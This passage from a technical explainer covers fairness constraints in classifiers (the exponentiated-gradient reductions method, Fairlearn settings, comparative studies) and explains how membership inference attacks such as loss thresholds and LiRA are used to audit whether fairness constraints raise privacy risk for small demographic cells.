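Let |K| be the number of inequalities and ρ the most by which any single classifier can overshoot one of them, which is at most 2 here. After t rounds,

ν_t ≤ B ln(|K| + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²B.

With the best step size, the bound on the distance from equilibrium after t rounds is 2ρB√(ln(|K| + 1)/t), so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of constraints. For example, going from four inequalities to eight adds about 37%.

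The accuracy and fairness of the final mixture on new people have bounds of their own. Let Q* be the most accurate randomised classifier that really meets the constraints, n the number of training examples and n_k the size of the smallest set of people in inequality k. For most common families of models, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

error(Q) ≤ error(Q*) + 2ν + O(1/√n),

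v_k(Q) ≤ b + (1 + 2ν)/B + O(1/√n_k).

The terms with ν and B come from stopping early and capping the Lagrange multipliers, and more computation shrinks them. Bringing (1 + 2ν)/B down to about 0.01 requires B to be about 100, and with ν = 0.01 and two groups, the theorem's worst-case bound is then 2.6 billion rounds. Nobody runs that many, so the useful quantity in practice is ν_t, which the algorithm computes as it runs and which is often small long before the theorem guarantees it.

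More computing cannot remove the last term, which depends on the number of people in the smallest set (a group for demographic parity, a cell for equalised odds). The proof limits how far a rate on the training data can differ from the true rate, for every classifier the learner might pick. Leaving aside a part that depends on the model family, the 95% limit is 0.034 for 10,000 people and 0.34 for 100. The Agarwal experiments on Adult trained on three quarters of the data, which includes roughly 12,000 women but only about 1,300 high-earning women. The limits are 0.03 for all the women and 0.09 for the high earners. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually smaller, but they also scale as 1/√n.

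The omitted term measures how well the model family can fit random labels. It is small for a linear model with many examples, but for a model flexible enough to fit any labelling it is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. The fairness guarantee is therefore weakest for small cells and flexible models, where training records are also easiest to recognise.

In theory, smaller cells should have looser bounds because their rates are estimated less precisely, but the 2018 experiments used the same bound for every constraint. In a cell of 20 people, changing one prediction moves the rate by 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.01 is finer than the data can support.

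Examples in small groups also get the largest cost adjustments. Because the adjustments average to zero over the data, the adjustment for each example in a group that makes up 1% of the data is 99 times as large as the average for the other examples. Dividing by p_a also means that changing this group's Lagrange multiplier changes its costs by about 100 times as much, so the search overshoots more for this group. In reweighing, by contrast, being small does not by itself raise a group's weights.

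### The 2018 comparison

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult (with sex as the protected attribute), ProPublica's COMPAS data (7,918 defendants, race), a national study of American law students (20,649 people, race) and a Dutch census (60,420 people, sex). They also tested it on Adult with four groups formed from sex and race. The learners were logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They trained on 75% of each data set and measured results on the rest, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.1. Every method could use the protected attribute when making predictions.

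The three methods compared with the reductions approach were reweighing, Hardt and colleagues' post-processing, and Kamiran and Calders' relabelling, which changes the labels of borderline training cases until the groups have the same rate of positive labels.

| Method | Fairness gap on test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Often still substantial | Among the best for the gap it reached |
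| Relabelling | Varied | Frequently worse than another method at the same gap |
| Post-processing | Statistically indistinguishable from zero | Sometimes lower than the reductions approach at a similar gap |
| Reductions approach | Any chosen size | Matched or beat the others, up to statistical uncertainty |

Nearly every method removed much of the fairness gap with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census data, where errors rose the most in relative terms. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but its results on the test data were very close to the full algorithm's.

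The reductions algorithm was bound to do best on the training data, because it searches for exactly the trade-offs that the comparison scores. The test data are better evidence, and many of the differences there were small. Reweighing's result is more informative because it shows the same failing that later tests found. The method loses little accuracy for the fairness it gains, but its one set of weights fixes how much fairness that is. Agarwal and colleagues also tried partial versions, with weights scaled between uniform and the full formula. These give a range of trade-offs, but the range still ends at the full formula.

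### Running it in Fairlearn

The code behind the 2018 paper became Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit. It is better maintained than AIF360. Fairlearn's version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*, a listing of package releases. AIF360 also offers the exponentiated-gradient method, with settings that follow Fairlearn's.

The user supplies a base learner and a constraint. The constraints listed in the *Reductions* chapter of Fairlearn's user guide are demographic parity, equalised odds, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, and equal error rates. For classification, the method handles only two labels, but a regression variant can cap each group's loss. The control features option applies the constraint within strata, for example among applicants with similar incomes. The guide advises caution because income reflects past discrimination.

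Fairlearn's difference_bound parameter is the tolerance b, so two groups' rates can differ by as much as 2b, but only if the groups are the same size. If one group makes up a tenth of the data, the gap can be at most 1.11b, because the overall rate is close to the larger group's. Users can set a ratio instead. With a ratio of 0.9, each group's rate must be at least 90% of the overall rate and at most 1/0.9 of it. The lowest group rate is then at least 81% of the highest on the training data, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

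Fairlearn's eps parameter is easy to confuse with the constraint tolerance, which is set by difference_bound. The eps parameter limits the sum of the Lagrange multipliers to B = 1/eps. By default, eps is 0.01 and training runs for at most 50 rounds. Fairlearn also uses linear programming to look for the best mixture of the models trained so far, which is one reason so few rounds can be enough.

The base learner has to accept example weights, which rules out nearest neighbours, as it does for reweighing. Inside a scikit-learn pipeline, the user must name the step that receives the weights. Since Fairlearn *v0.13.0*, the data can have more than two dimensions, so a base learner can take images directly. The larger problem with neural networks is having to retrain them, possibly 50 times or more.

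The finished model does not need the protected attribute to make predictions, unless the user included it among the features. Its predictions can vary between calls on identical data. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* notes that many fairness definitions require this randomness. The toolkit exposes the probabilities, so a user can at least report them.

According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, the method may reduce accuracy significantly, and practitioners cannot always see the trade-off clearly. Fairlearn's guide suggests training with several tolerances and plotting the results, and its example uses 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The plot should use data outside the training set.

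### Constraints that hold only in training

A model that classifies every training example correctly already satisfies equalised odds on the training data, because its positive prediction rate is 100% for positive examples and 0% for negative examples in every group. The algorithm therefore returns the ordinary model, however unequal its errors on new people. A demographic parity constraint can still have some effect, because a model that reproduces the labels also reproduces the gap between groups in the rate of positive labels.

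In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) ran the method around XGBoost, a popular implementation of boosted trees, on 12 tasks from data sets including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with three random seeds. The ordinary model had an average demographic parity gap of 0.100 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.099. Training for demographic parity cut the demographic parity gap to 0.062 at best. Training for equalised odds cut the equalised-odds gap only to 0.083, while one of the runs trained for demographic parity cut it to 0.065. The equalised-odds constraint would have little effect if the model made few errors on the training data, and boosted trees with default settings come close to fitting small data sets perfectly. Shallower trees or stronger regularisation would leave more training errors for the constraint to act on.

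In the same test, Kenfack and colleagues also varied the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.9, but with demographic parity as the target, the gaps stayed between 0.062 and 0.072. A tolerance of 0.9 should hardly constrain the model, so the gap at that setting should have been close to the ordinary model's 0.100. The most likely explanation is that the experiment varied eps and left difference_bound at its default of 0.01. If so, the test is weak evidence of how well users can tune the trade-off, though it shows how easily they can change the wrong parameter.

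They also found that the AUC fell from 0.803 to about 0.70. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Accuracy hardly changed (0.780 against 0.777). The mixture outputs decisions, or averages of decisions, instead of finely graded scores, so it ranks people badly even when its yes-or-no answers are nearly as good. This makes it unsuitable for someone who needs a ranking, such as a lender setting interest rates.

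Training for one fairness constraint can also worsen other measures of fairness. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, ran the original method around logistic regression with ten-fold cross-validation, in which every record serves once as test data. On Adult, training for demographic parity widened the gaps in error rates between groups. This is to be expected when high earners are much more common among the men than among the women. To give men and women positive predictions equally often, the model has to miss more high-earning men, wrongly pick more low-earning women, or both.

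Boubekraoui and colleagues' extension enforces demographic parity and equalised odds together and handles more than two labels. It gives each example one weight per label and trains on the label with the largest weight. On the binary data sets, it reduced the gap on every fairness definition they measured, but usually by less than the original method did on the one definition it targeted. With more than two labels, it worked better with XGBoost than with random forests, which average many independently grown trees. They suggest that XGBoost responds smoothly to small changes in the costs while random forests respond noisily, though they did not test this directly. Changing the tolerance and step size made little difference except on the two data sets with the most labels.

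### Alternatives that avoid retraining

In the 2018 comparison, post-processing sometimes lost more accuracy than the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, after thousands of model evaluations on several tabular data sets. They adjusted the outputs of their most accurate model, whatever method had produced it, and the resulting trade-offs between accuracy and fairness matched or beat those of every other method they could feasibly evaluate.

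Cruz and Hardt trace the earlier results to two mistakes. Some studies compared methods built on different base models, so a better base model was mistaken for a better fairness method. Others compared a method that had removed the whole gap with one that had been allowed to keep some of it. The second mistake plausibly affected the 2018 tests, where post-processing always aimed for a gap of zero. To make the comparison fair, Cruz and Hardt run post-processing roughly in reverse, which recovers the unconstrained model behind a fair one.

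Their result is a strong reason to try post-processing first, at least on tabular data where the law allows decisions to depend on the person's group. Unlike the reductions approach, post-processing needs the person's group for every new case. Post-processing also works on any classifier already in use, which is why *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses Fairlearn's version, ThresholdOptimizer, in its eight evaluations.

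Post-processing can now also handle the fairness definitions that the reductions approach has to leave out. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, work out which combinations of true and false positive rates each group can reach by moving the decision threshold or choosing at random between thresholds. They then search those combinations for the most accurate set that meets the fairness constraints. Predictive parity involves a ratio of rates, which is not linear, but fixing a target value for that ratio makes the constraint linear, so they solve a linear program for each value on a grid. On COMPAS and a census income data set, the method approximately met demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at once and changed few of the original model's decisions.

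Kenfack and colleagues propose avoiding task-specific training. They train their model, FairTFM, on synthetic data sets to predict labels while hiding whichever feature the user marks as protected. For a new task, FairTFM takes the labelled records as context and predicts in a single pass. By contrast, their 12-task comparison took 1,188 runs of the reductions approach, each with its own rounds of training.

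On those tasks, a mild version of FairTFM had a demographic parity gap of 0.049 and kept the AUC at 0.803, but its accuracy was 0.752, against 0.777 for the reductions approach. On Alabama census data with age as the protected attribute, the reductions approach gave better trade-offs for equalised odds and equal opportunity. Neither method is clearly better overall, and the likely error in the tolerance setting makes the 12-task comparison less fair to the reductions approach than it looks. New methods will still be compared with the reductions approach, as Defrance and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use fairness methods from 2016 to 2019 as baselines.

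## Measuring how much a model reveals about each group

To measure how easily an outsider could pick out the people in a model's training data, an auditor who knows who those people are attempts the same task. The model's accuracy and fairness gap don't measure this.

### The membership game

Researchers define leakage through a game between a trainer and an attacker.

1. The trainer draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
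2. The trainer flips a fair coin. On heads, the trainer picks an example from the training set, and on tails a new example from the population.
3. The attacker receives the example with its true label and may query the model.
4. The attacker guesses whether the example is a member.

Privacy risk is the probability that the attacker guesses correctly, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It equals the average of the attacker's accuracy on members and its accuracy on non-members. In Chang and Shokri's version, the attacker names a person and the trainer then includes or omits that person. This gives every individual a privacy risk, and a cell's risk is the average over the people in it. Other papers, including *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022), report the advantage over guessing, which is twice the privacy risk minus one, so a risk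 of 0.6 is an advantage of 0.2.

In an audit, the members are the training records and the non-members are records kept out of training. Both must come from the same source, because if the non-members are, for example, a year newer, the test may detect the year instead of membership. With resampled data, records that were never drawn count as non-members.

### One loss threshold or one per cell

The simplest attack classifies a person as a member if the loss on that person is below a threshold. In an example with two groups of eight people, all with the same true label, each group is one cell.

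| | Member losses | Non-member losses |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Group B | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 | 1.0, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 |

A single threshold classifies at most 11 of the 16 people correctly, for example at 0.95 or 1.5. Giving each group its own threshold raises the total to 13.

| Thresholds | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for all | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
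| 0.17 for A, 0.95 for B | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The model fits group B badly, so most members of B have higher losses than any non-member of A. A loss threshold high enough to work for B labels everyone in A a member, which makes A look safe. Lowering the shared threshold to 0.17 makes B look safe instead, with a measured risk of 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B.

Chang and Shokri saw the same effect in an ordinary model trained on synthetic data. For the smallest cell, which held 2% of the records, the measured risk was 52.9% with a shared threshold and 61.8% with the cell's own threshold. Using separate thresholds raised the measured risk for the other three cells by at most 1.6 percentage points.

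People within a cell differ too. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated their experiment 400 times on images of handwritten digits and gave each image its own threshold. When they treated each digit as a group, the advantage differed by 4.92 percentage points between the most and least exposed digits, compared with 2.45 points under a single threshold and 1.25 points under one threshold per digit.

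### Thresholds chosen with knowledge of the members

Finding the best threshold in the example required knowing who the members were. The resulting score is the highest the loss-threshold test can reach on those records, and an outsider, who has to guess the threshold, will usually do worse. Other attacks may use more than the loss, so they could score higher.

In a small cell the ceiling is also too high, because the best threshold fits chance differences in the losses. With four members and four non-members, the best threshold scores 0.67 on average even if the model reveals nothing and both groups' losses come from the same distribution. It scores at least 0.75 in 40% of samples and at least 0.88 in 11%, so group A's score above is no evidence of leakage and group B's is weak evidence.

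| Members (and as many non-members) | Average score of the best threshold when nothing leaks | 95% margin for a threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | ±0.35 |
| 25 | 0.58 | ±0.14 |
| 100 | 0.54 | ±0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | ±0.02 |

The values in the middle column are for the case where no two losses are equal. With n members and n non-members, each value is about 0.5 + (√(πn) − 1)/(4n). The margins are for scores near 0.5.

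Kulynych and colleagues demonstrated this bias with a classifier fixed in advance, which could not reveal anything. Using Chang and Shokri's data design, the best-threshold test measured an advantage of about 4%, or a risk of 0.52, for the smallest cell, which had 50 examples. This is less than the table suggests, possibly because a fixed classifier can give many people the same loss, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. The bias grew as the group shrank. An auditor who uses this method to compare a small cell with a large one will therefore tend to find the small one more exposed, even when neither is exposed.

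The bias matters less for the privacy cost of fairness, which is the difference between two models' risks on the same cell. Kulynych and colleagues expect the bias to cancel in the subtraction. The cancellation can only be approximate, because chance has less influence on the best threshold when members and non-members are far apart.

Using the cell's average training loss as the threshold avoided this bias in their tests. An auditor with enough records can also choose the threshold on half of the cell and score it on the other half. It also helps to shuffle the member and non-member labels a thousand times, searching for the best threshold each time, to estimate the score expected by chance in that cell.

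### Confident guesses about a few people

Average accuracy weighs all mistakes equally and hides whether an attack's success is concentrated on a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reliably reveals whether anyone's data was used in training.

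They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. On a standard set of small photographs, the loss-threshold attack was about 60% accurate but could confidently identify only non-members. The 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members, but among the 1% with the lowest losses, where the attack should have been most certain, only 48% were members.

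False positives matter even more when members are rare. If a share π of the people the attacker checks are members, then the share of flagged people who really are members is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an attack that flags 90% of members and 70% of non-members, for an accuracy of 60%. When 1% of the people are members, only 1.3% of those flagged are. An attack that flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members has an accuracy of just 55%, but half of the people it flags are members.

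Small cells limit how low a false positive rate an auditor can check. *ImpMIA* (2025) points out that even 25,000 non-members allow only two false positives at a rate of 0.01%. Adult has roughly 1,770 high-earning women. Splitting them evenly into members and non-members leaves about 885 non-members, so a single false positive is a rate of 0.11%. With 25 non-members, a single false positive is a rate of 4%. Pooling results over many retrained models adds observations but no new people, so the estimate still depends on who those few people are.

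### The likelihood ratio attack

A low loss is weak evidence that the model trained on someone, because some people are easy to predict either way. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates how the model would behave on a particular person's record if it had trained on that record and if it had not.

1. Train many "shadow" models on random halves of a pool of similar data, so that each person is in the training data of half of them.
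2. For each person, record every shadow model's confidence p in the true label as a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas logits roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the logits from models trained with the person and another to the logits from models trained without.
4. Query the audited model and divide the first distribution's density at the observed logit by the second's. Flag the person as a member if this likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff.

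Suppose the audited model has a confidence of 0.85 in the true label of each of two people, and the logits have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every case.

| | Typical confidence when left out | Typical confidence when included | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | About 360 |
| Person 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Both people have a loss of 0.163, so no loss threshold can separate them. LiRA flags the first but gives no information about the second. No test with the same false positive rate can detect more members than a likelihood ratio test that uses the true distributions, but LiRA has only estimates of them. On the photographs, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold found none, although their average accuracies were close (63.8% and 59.4%).

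Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their tests. An offline version takes less computation. It uses only models trained without the person and measures how unusual the observed confidence would be for a non-member. Auditing a fair model requires training the shadow models with the same fairness method as the original and recomputing the weights on each random half of the data. This takes little computation for reweighing, but the reductions approach trains a model in each of up to 50 rounds, so 256 shadow models could require 12,800 training runs.

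Suleymanov and colleagues adapted the attack to cells by fitting one pair of normal distributions to each cell instead of each person, and they averaged 20 runs to steady the estimates. Fitting by cell needs less data, but it loses much of LiRA's strength because the two people in the table would share one pair of distributions if they were in the same cell.

In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show that LiRA's shadow models resemble each other too much when they are trained on halves of one fixed pool. The estimated variance between them is about half its true size, which makes the two distributions look 1.4 times as far apart and an attack AUC of 0.60 appear as 0.64. Doubling the estimated variances is a simple correction, though it tended to go too far on Adult. They also warn against applying a single cutoff to everyone's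 pooled scores, because a false positive rate that averages 0.1% may be much higher for some people. Rescaling each person's logits by the mean and standard deviation from the models that left that person out makes the rates equal.

An outside attacker also has to set the cutoff without knowing which records are members of the training set. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) used shadow models to set cutoffs, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. Against an image model trained to limit overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. About 91% of flagged images were members when members made up a tenth of the candidates, and 67% when they made up a hundredth.

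These results make LiRA look weaker in practice than in an audit. But a model that resists LiRA may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack, so any measured risk is a lower bound. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares each person's likelihood ratio with those of reference people who were not in the training data. This raised the true positive rate by more than 25% at low false positive rates.

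### One number from a binary classifier

A binary classifier returns two confidences that add up to one, so the second gives an attacker no additional information. An attacker who knows the true label can also compute the confidence, the loss and the logit from any one of the three. A model that sorts photographs into ten classes may reveal more, because the way it spreads its confidence over the wrong classes may differ between members and non-members of the training set.

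In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to attack binary classifiers and found that the attacks only applied a threshold to the classifier's confidence score. Moving the threshold to catch more members of the training data also caught more non-members. LiRA did little better against their ordinary model, finding 0.6% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker can improve on this only by knowing more about the person, such as their group, or by having other models to compare with.

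Attackers who see only yes-or-no decisions learn even less. Kulynych and colleagues prove that if an attacker can see only whether a prediction is right, no attack on an overfitted model beats guessing "member" whenever the prediction is right. The randomised classifiers that the reductions approach produces also return only decisions, but if the classifier draws a fresh model for each query, an attacker can send the same case 1,000 times and estimate its probability of a positive decision to within about 0.03. The audit should therefore test the outputs that an outsider could collect, including averages over repeated queries.

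### When groups are unequally exposed

Kulynych and colleagues show that an attack can succeed exactly when the information the attacker uses, such as the loss, is distributed differently among members and non-members. The best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference any rule can produce between the share of members it flags and the share of non-members it flags.

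Membership in the training set can leak even when members and non-members have the same average loss. Suppose every member has a loss of 0.5, while 90% of non-members have a loss of 0.4 and the other 10% have a loss of 1.4. Both averages are 0.5, so the model does not overfit on average, but anyone with a loss of 0.5 must be a member.

The same result holds within a group if the attacker knows which group each person belongs to. Two groups then face the same worst-case risk if and only if the distance between members and non-members is the same in both. If the attacker does not know the group, the distance is only an upper limit on the risk. In Kulynych and colleagues' simulations, smaller groups were more exposed, and risk also differed slightly between groups of equal size when one was harder to learn. Risk can differ between groups even when it is low overall. A small neural network trained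 on Adult had an average advantage of only 0.4%, but its risk differed significantly between racial groups.

A model can have equal error rates across groups even if the distance between its confidence on members and non-members of the training data varies by group. For example, a model might give everyone in group A a confidence of 0.6 in the true label, but in group B give members 0.99 and non-members 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, every decision is right, so equalised odds holds on the training data and on new people. But group A's privacy risk is 0.5 and group B's is 1.

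A fairness constraint limits unequal exposure when it equalises the quantity that the attacker uses. If the groups' distributions of that quantity differ by at most γ on the training data and at most γ + δ in the population, the attacker's advantage differs between the groups by at most 2γ + δ. With γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.07. Demographic parity gives this protection against an attacker who sees only decisions, but not against one who can compute losses. The limit applies only to the difference between groups, so both could still be equally exposed.

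Kulynych and colleagues tested this with logistic regression and Fairlearn's post-processing. On synthetic data, the constraints cut the difference between groups in exposure to loss-based attacks by about two thirds. On 50,000 Texas hospital records, the model with demographic parity had a significant difference in exposure between the largest racial group and three others that the ordinary model did not have. The attacks' overall advantage in that model was only about 1.2%, so the practical harm was probably small. The tests compared 200 models trained on overlapping halves of the same data, which may make differences look more certain than they are.

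### What to report for each cell

Averages can hide much higher risks for individual records. Jälkö and colleagues cite a result from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) in which an attack detected one record 99.9% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with an average of 4% across all records. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) describes similar work by Knolle and colleagues, in which attacks on medical models succeeded almost perfectly for some patients. Some groups were over-represented among the most exposed patients, though *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that group size partly explains this.

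Finding such people by their true positive rates requires very many shadow models. Knolle and colleagues instead compute an AUC for each person from the two normal distributions. They divide the difference between the means by the square root of the sum of the variances, then convert the result to a probability with the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This gives AUCs of 0.998 and 0.59 for the two people in the LiRA example.

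*Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) found that different attacks flag different training-set members. Jebreel and Sánchez found that, at extremely low false positive rates, the same attack also flags different people from one run to the next, though rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable. An audit that lists exposed people should therefore use more than one attack and several training runs.

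For the fair model, and for an ordinary model trained on the same data, the audit should report the following for every cell:

- The number of members and non-members, the number of training runs, and the attacks used.
- Training and test accuracy, average training and test loss, and the ratio of test loss to training loss. The ratio can reveal what accuracy hides. One of Jebreel and Sánchez's image models had 99.9% training accuracy and 93.6% test accuracy, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss.
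- Overlaid histograms of the logits of members and non-members.
- Privacy risk with a 95% interval, how the auditor chose the threshold, and the score that the same search reaches after shuffling the membership labels.
- The true positive rate at the lowest false positive rate that the cell can support, with the number of false positives behind it.
- A curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with both axes on logarithmic scales, because ordinary axes squeeze the low rates into a corner.
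- The spread of the individual AUCs, and the cell's share of the most exposed 1% of people beside its share of the data.
- The privacy cost of fairness, calculated separately for each run so that its variation is visible.

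## The reductions approach and memorised examples in small cells

In a paper circulated in 2020 and finalised in 2021, Chang and Shokri were the first to ask whether a fairness constraint makes a classifier leak more about its training data. Earlier studies of the reverse effect had found that training with differential privacy, which uses random noise to mask individual records, reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. Chang and Shokri used the reductions approach, mostly to enforce equalised odds, and compared each cell's privacy risk in the fair model with its risk in an ordinary model.

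### A synthetic cell of 50 records

The first experiments used 2,500 synthetic records with two numerical features each. A minority group made up 20% of the records, and only a tenth of that group had a negative label. The smallest cell, the minority negatives, therefore had about 50 records, compared with 1,000 majority negatives.

These 50 are also the hardest to classify. According to Suleymanov and colleagues, who later rebuilt the data, majority negatives cluster around (−5, 0) and majority positives around (2, 3), 7.6 units apart. Minority negatives cluster around (0, −1), only 3.2 units from the centre of the minority positives at (1, 2), and the records in every cell spread two or three units in each direction. A straight boundary halfway between the two majority centres puts the centre of the minority negatives on the positive side, so a model that suits the majority misclassifies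 many of them.

Chang and Shokri trained small neural networks with and without the constraint and averaged the results of 30 runs. The fairness tolerance was 0.001. Each entry below gives the ordinary network's result and then the fair network's.

| Cell | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority negatives (2% of records) | 52.2% → 80.1% | 39.1% → 49.2% | 0.639 → 0.688 |
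| Majority negatives (40%) | 85.6% → 80.2% | 84.7% → 79.2% | 0.521 → 0.521 |
| Minority positives (18%) | 85.3% → 88.4% | 86.2% → 88.1% | 0.518 → 0.542 |
| Majority positives (40%) | 89.8% → 88.5% | 89.5% → 88.3% | 0.523 → 0.518 |

On the training data, the ordinary network's accuracy was 33 percentage points lower on minority negatives than on majority negatives. The constraint closed almost all of that gap. In a training set of 2,500, this meant about 14 more correct answers among the 50 minority negatives and 54 fewer among the 1,000 majority negatives.

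One more correct answer among the 50 minority negatives raises that cell's accuracy by two points, so fitting a few individuals is an easy way to meet the constraint. The cost adjustments also encourage this, since they are largest for small cells. Here, doubling the weight of the minority negatives reduces the weight of the 1,000 majority negatives by only 5%.

Most of what the network learned about those extra 14 people did not apply to anyone else. Training accuracy in the cell rose by 27.9 points, but test accuracy rose by only 10.1. The two negative cells were level on the training data but 30 points apart on the test data. That gap is smaller than the ordinary network's 46 points but still far above the tolerance. In the runs for which Chang and Shokri report the fairness gap itself, the fair networks had a gap of 0.001 on training data and 0.275 on test data.

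They also measured memorisation, which is how much higher the loss on an example is without that example in the training data than with it. Average memorisation roughly doubled for minority negatives, to 0.58, and barely changed in the other three cells. Since loss is minus the logarithm of confidence, 0.58 means the network's confidence in a person's true label was typically 1.8 times as high if that person was in the training data, compared with about 1.3 times for the ordinary network.

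As a result, the losses of members and non-members in the small cell overlap less, and the best threshold separates them with fewer mistakes. Most of the 20 records that the fair networks exposed most were in this cell, which holds the minority negatives. Within the cell, the records whose training accuracy improved most were also the ones that the attacker became better at recognising as members.

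The fair network's risk for this cell was higher than the ordinary network's by 0.049, 0.074 and 0.076 in three separate sets of runs. The differences between these estimates are probably noise, since the ordinary network's risk for the cell varied from 0.607 to 0.639 between sets. The best-threshold test also has a small-sample bias that inflates each risk. With 50 members and 50 non-members, it scores about 0.56 on average when nothing leaks. This bias is larger for the ordinary network than for the fair one, so the measured increase is, if anything, a little too low.

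### When the cost grows and when it disappears

Tightening the tolerance raised the small cell's training accuracy, memorisation and privacy risk together. To test the effect of the original unfairness, Chang and Shokri moved the centre of the minority negatives, which made the cell easier or harder for an ordinary network. A plot in their conference slides covers fairness gaps in the ordinary network from about 0.1 to 0.6, and shows that the constraint adds more privacy risk as the gap grows.

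Shrinking the minority group, or the share of it with a negative label, raised the privacy risk. Adding more data while keeping every cell's share the same lowered the risk in both ordinary and fair networks, because each cell then contained more people.

The fairness definition determines which cells the constraint can change. In another set of runs, the ordinary networks had a privacy risk of 0.607 for minority negatives.

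| Constraint | Training accuracy, minority negatives | Test accuracy | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 41.6% | 0.607 |
| Equalised odds | 81.2% | 53.8% | 0.683 |
| Equal false positive rates | 83.1% | 54.5% | 0.679 |
| Equal opportunity | 47.4% | 39.1% | 0.605 |

Chang and Shokri describe the patterns as similar across definitions, but equal opportunity is a clear exception. It compares only people with a positive label, and the ordinary networks already treated those people nearly alike (85.8% accuracy for the minority, 89.2% for the majority). The constraint did not push the network to fit minority examples with a negative label, so neither their risk nor the network's poor accuracy on them changed.

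Post-processing had the opposite effect on privacy. Hardt and colleagues' method, applied to the ordinary networks from the first table, lowered the risk for minority negatives from 0.639 to 0.55 and brought every other cell below 0.51. It reached equality by reducing test accuracy on the majority negatives from 84.7% to 47.9%, while accuracy on minority negatives hardly changed. Weighting the cells by size gives the following overall results on test data.

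| Model | Overall test accuracy | Difference between the two negative cells | Privacy risk, minority negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 45.6 points | 0.639 |
| Reductions approach | 83.8% | 30.0 points | 0.688 |
| Post-processing | 72.3% | 6.9 points | 0.55 |

Post-processing made error rates for new people far more equal and gave an attacker less information, but it lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points. The privacy gain depends on whether an outsider can see the original network's scores, which still carry the original risk of 0.639.

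### Decision trees on real records

The real datasets Chang and Shokri used were Law School (16,672 students, labelled by bar exam result), Bank Marketing (24,391 customers, labelled by whether they signed up for a deposit account) and COMPAS (4,302 defendants). They trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. The models were decision trees that apply at most ten yes-or-no tests to each person, again with a tolerance of 0.001, and the results are averages of 20 runs. They ran the Law School and COMPAS experiments twice, once for race and once for sex.

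For each experiment, the table shows the cell that Chang and Shokri call unprivileged, meaning the one where the ordinary trees performed worse than on the same label in the other group.

| Data and protected attribute | Worst-served cell | Share of data | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, race | White students who failed | 2.7% | 0.711 → 0.818 |
| Law School, sex | Men who failed | 2.5% | 0.724 → 0.788 |
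| Bank, age | Customers 25 or older who signed up | 12.0% | 0.611 → 0.644 |
| COMPAS, race | White defendants who reoffended | 15.6% | 0.611 → 0.648 |
| COMPAS, sex | Men who did not reoffend | 39.9% | 0.569 → 0.591 |

The risk rose in all five. Chang and Shokri conclude in their slides that protecting underprivileged groups with fair machine learning increases their privacy risk, but "underprivileged" can be misleading here. The ordinary trees were better at spotting future failures among non-white law students than among white ones. The constraint "helped" the cell of white students who failed by predicting their failure more often.

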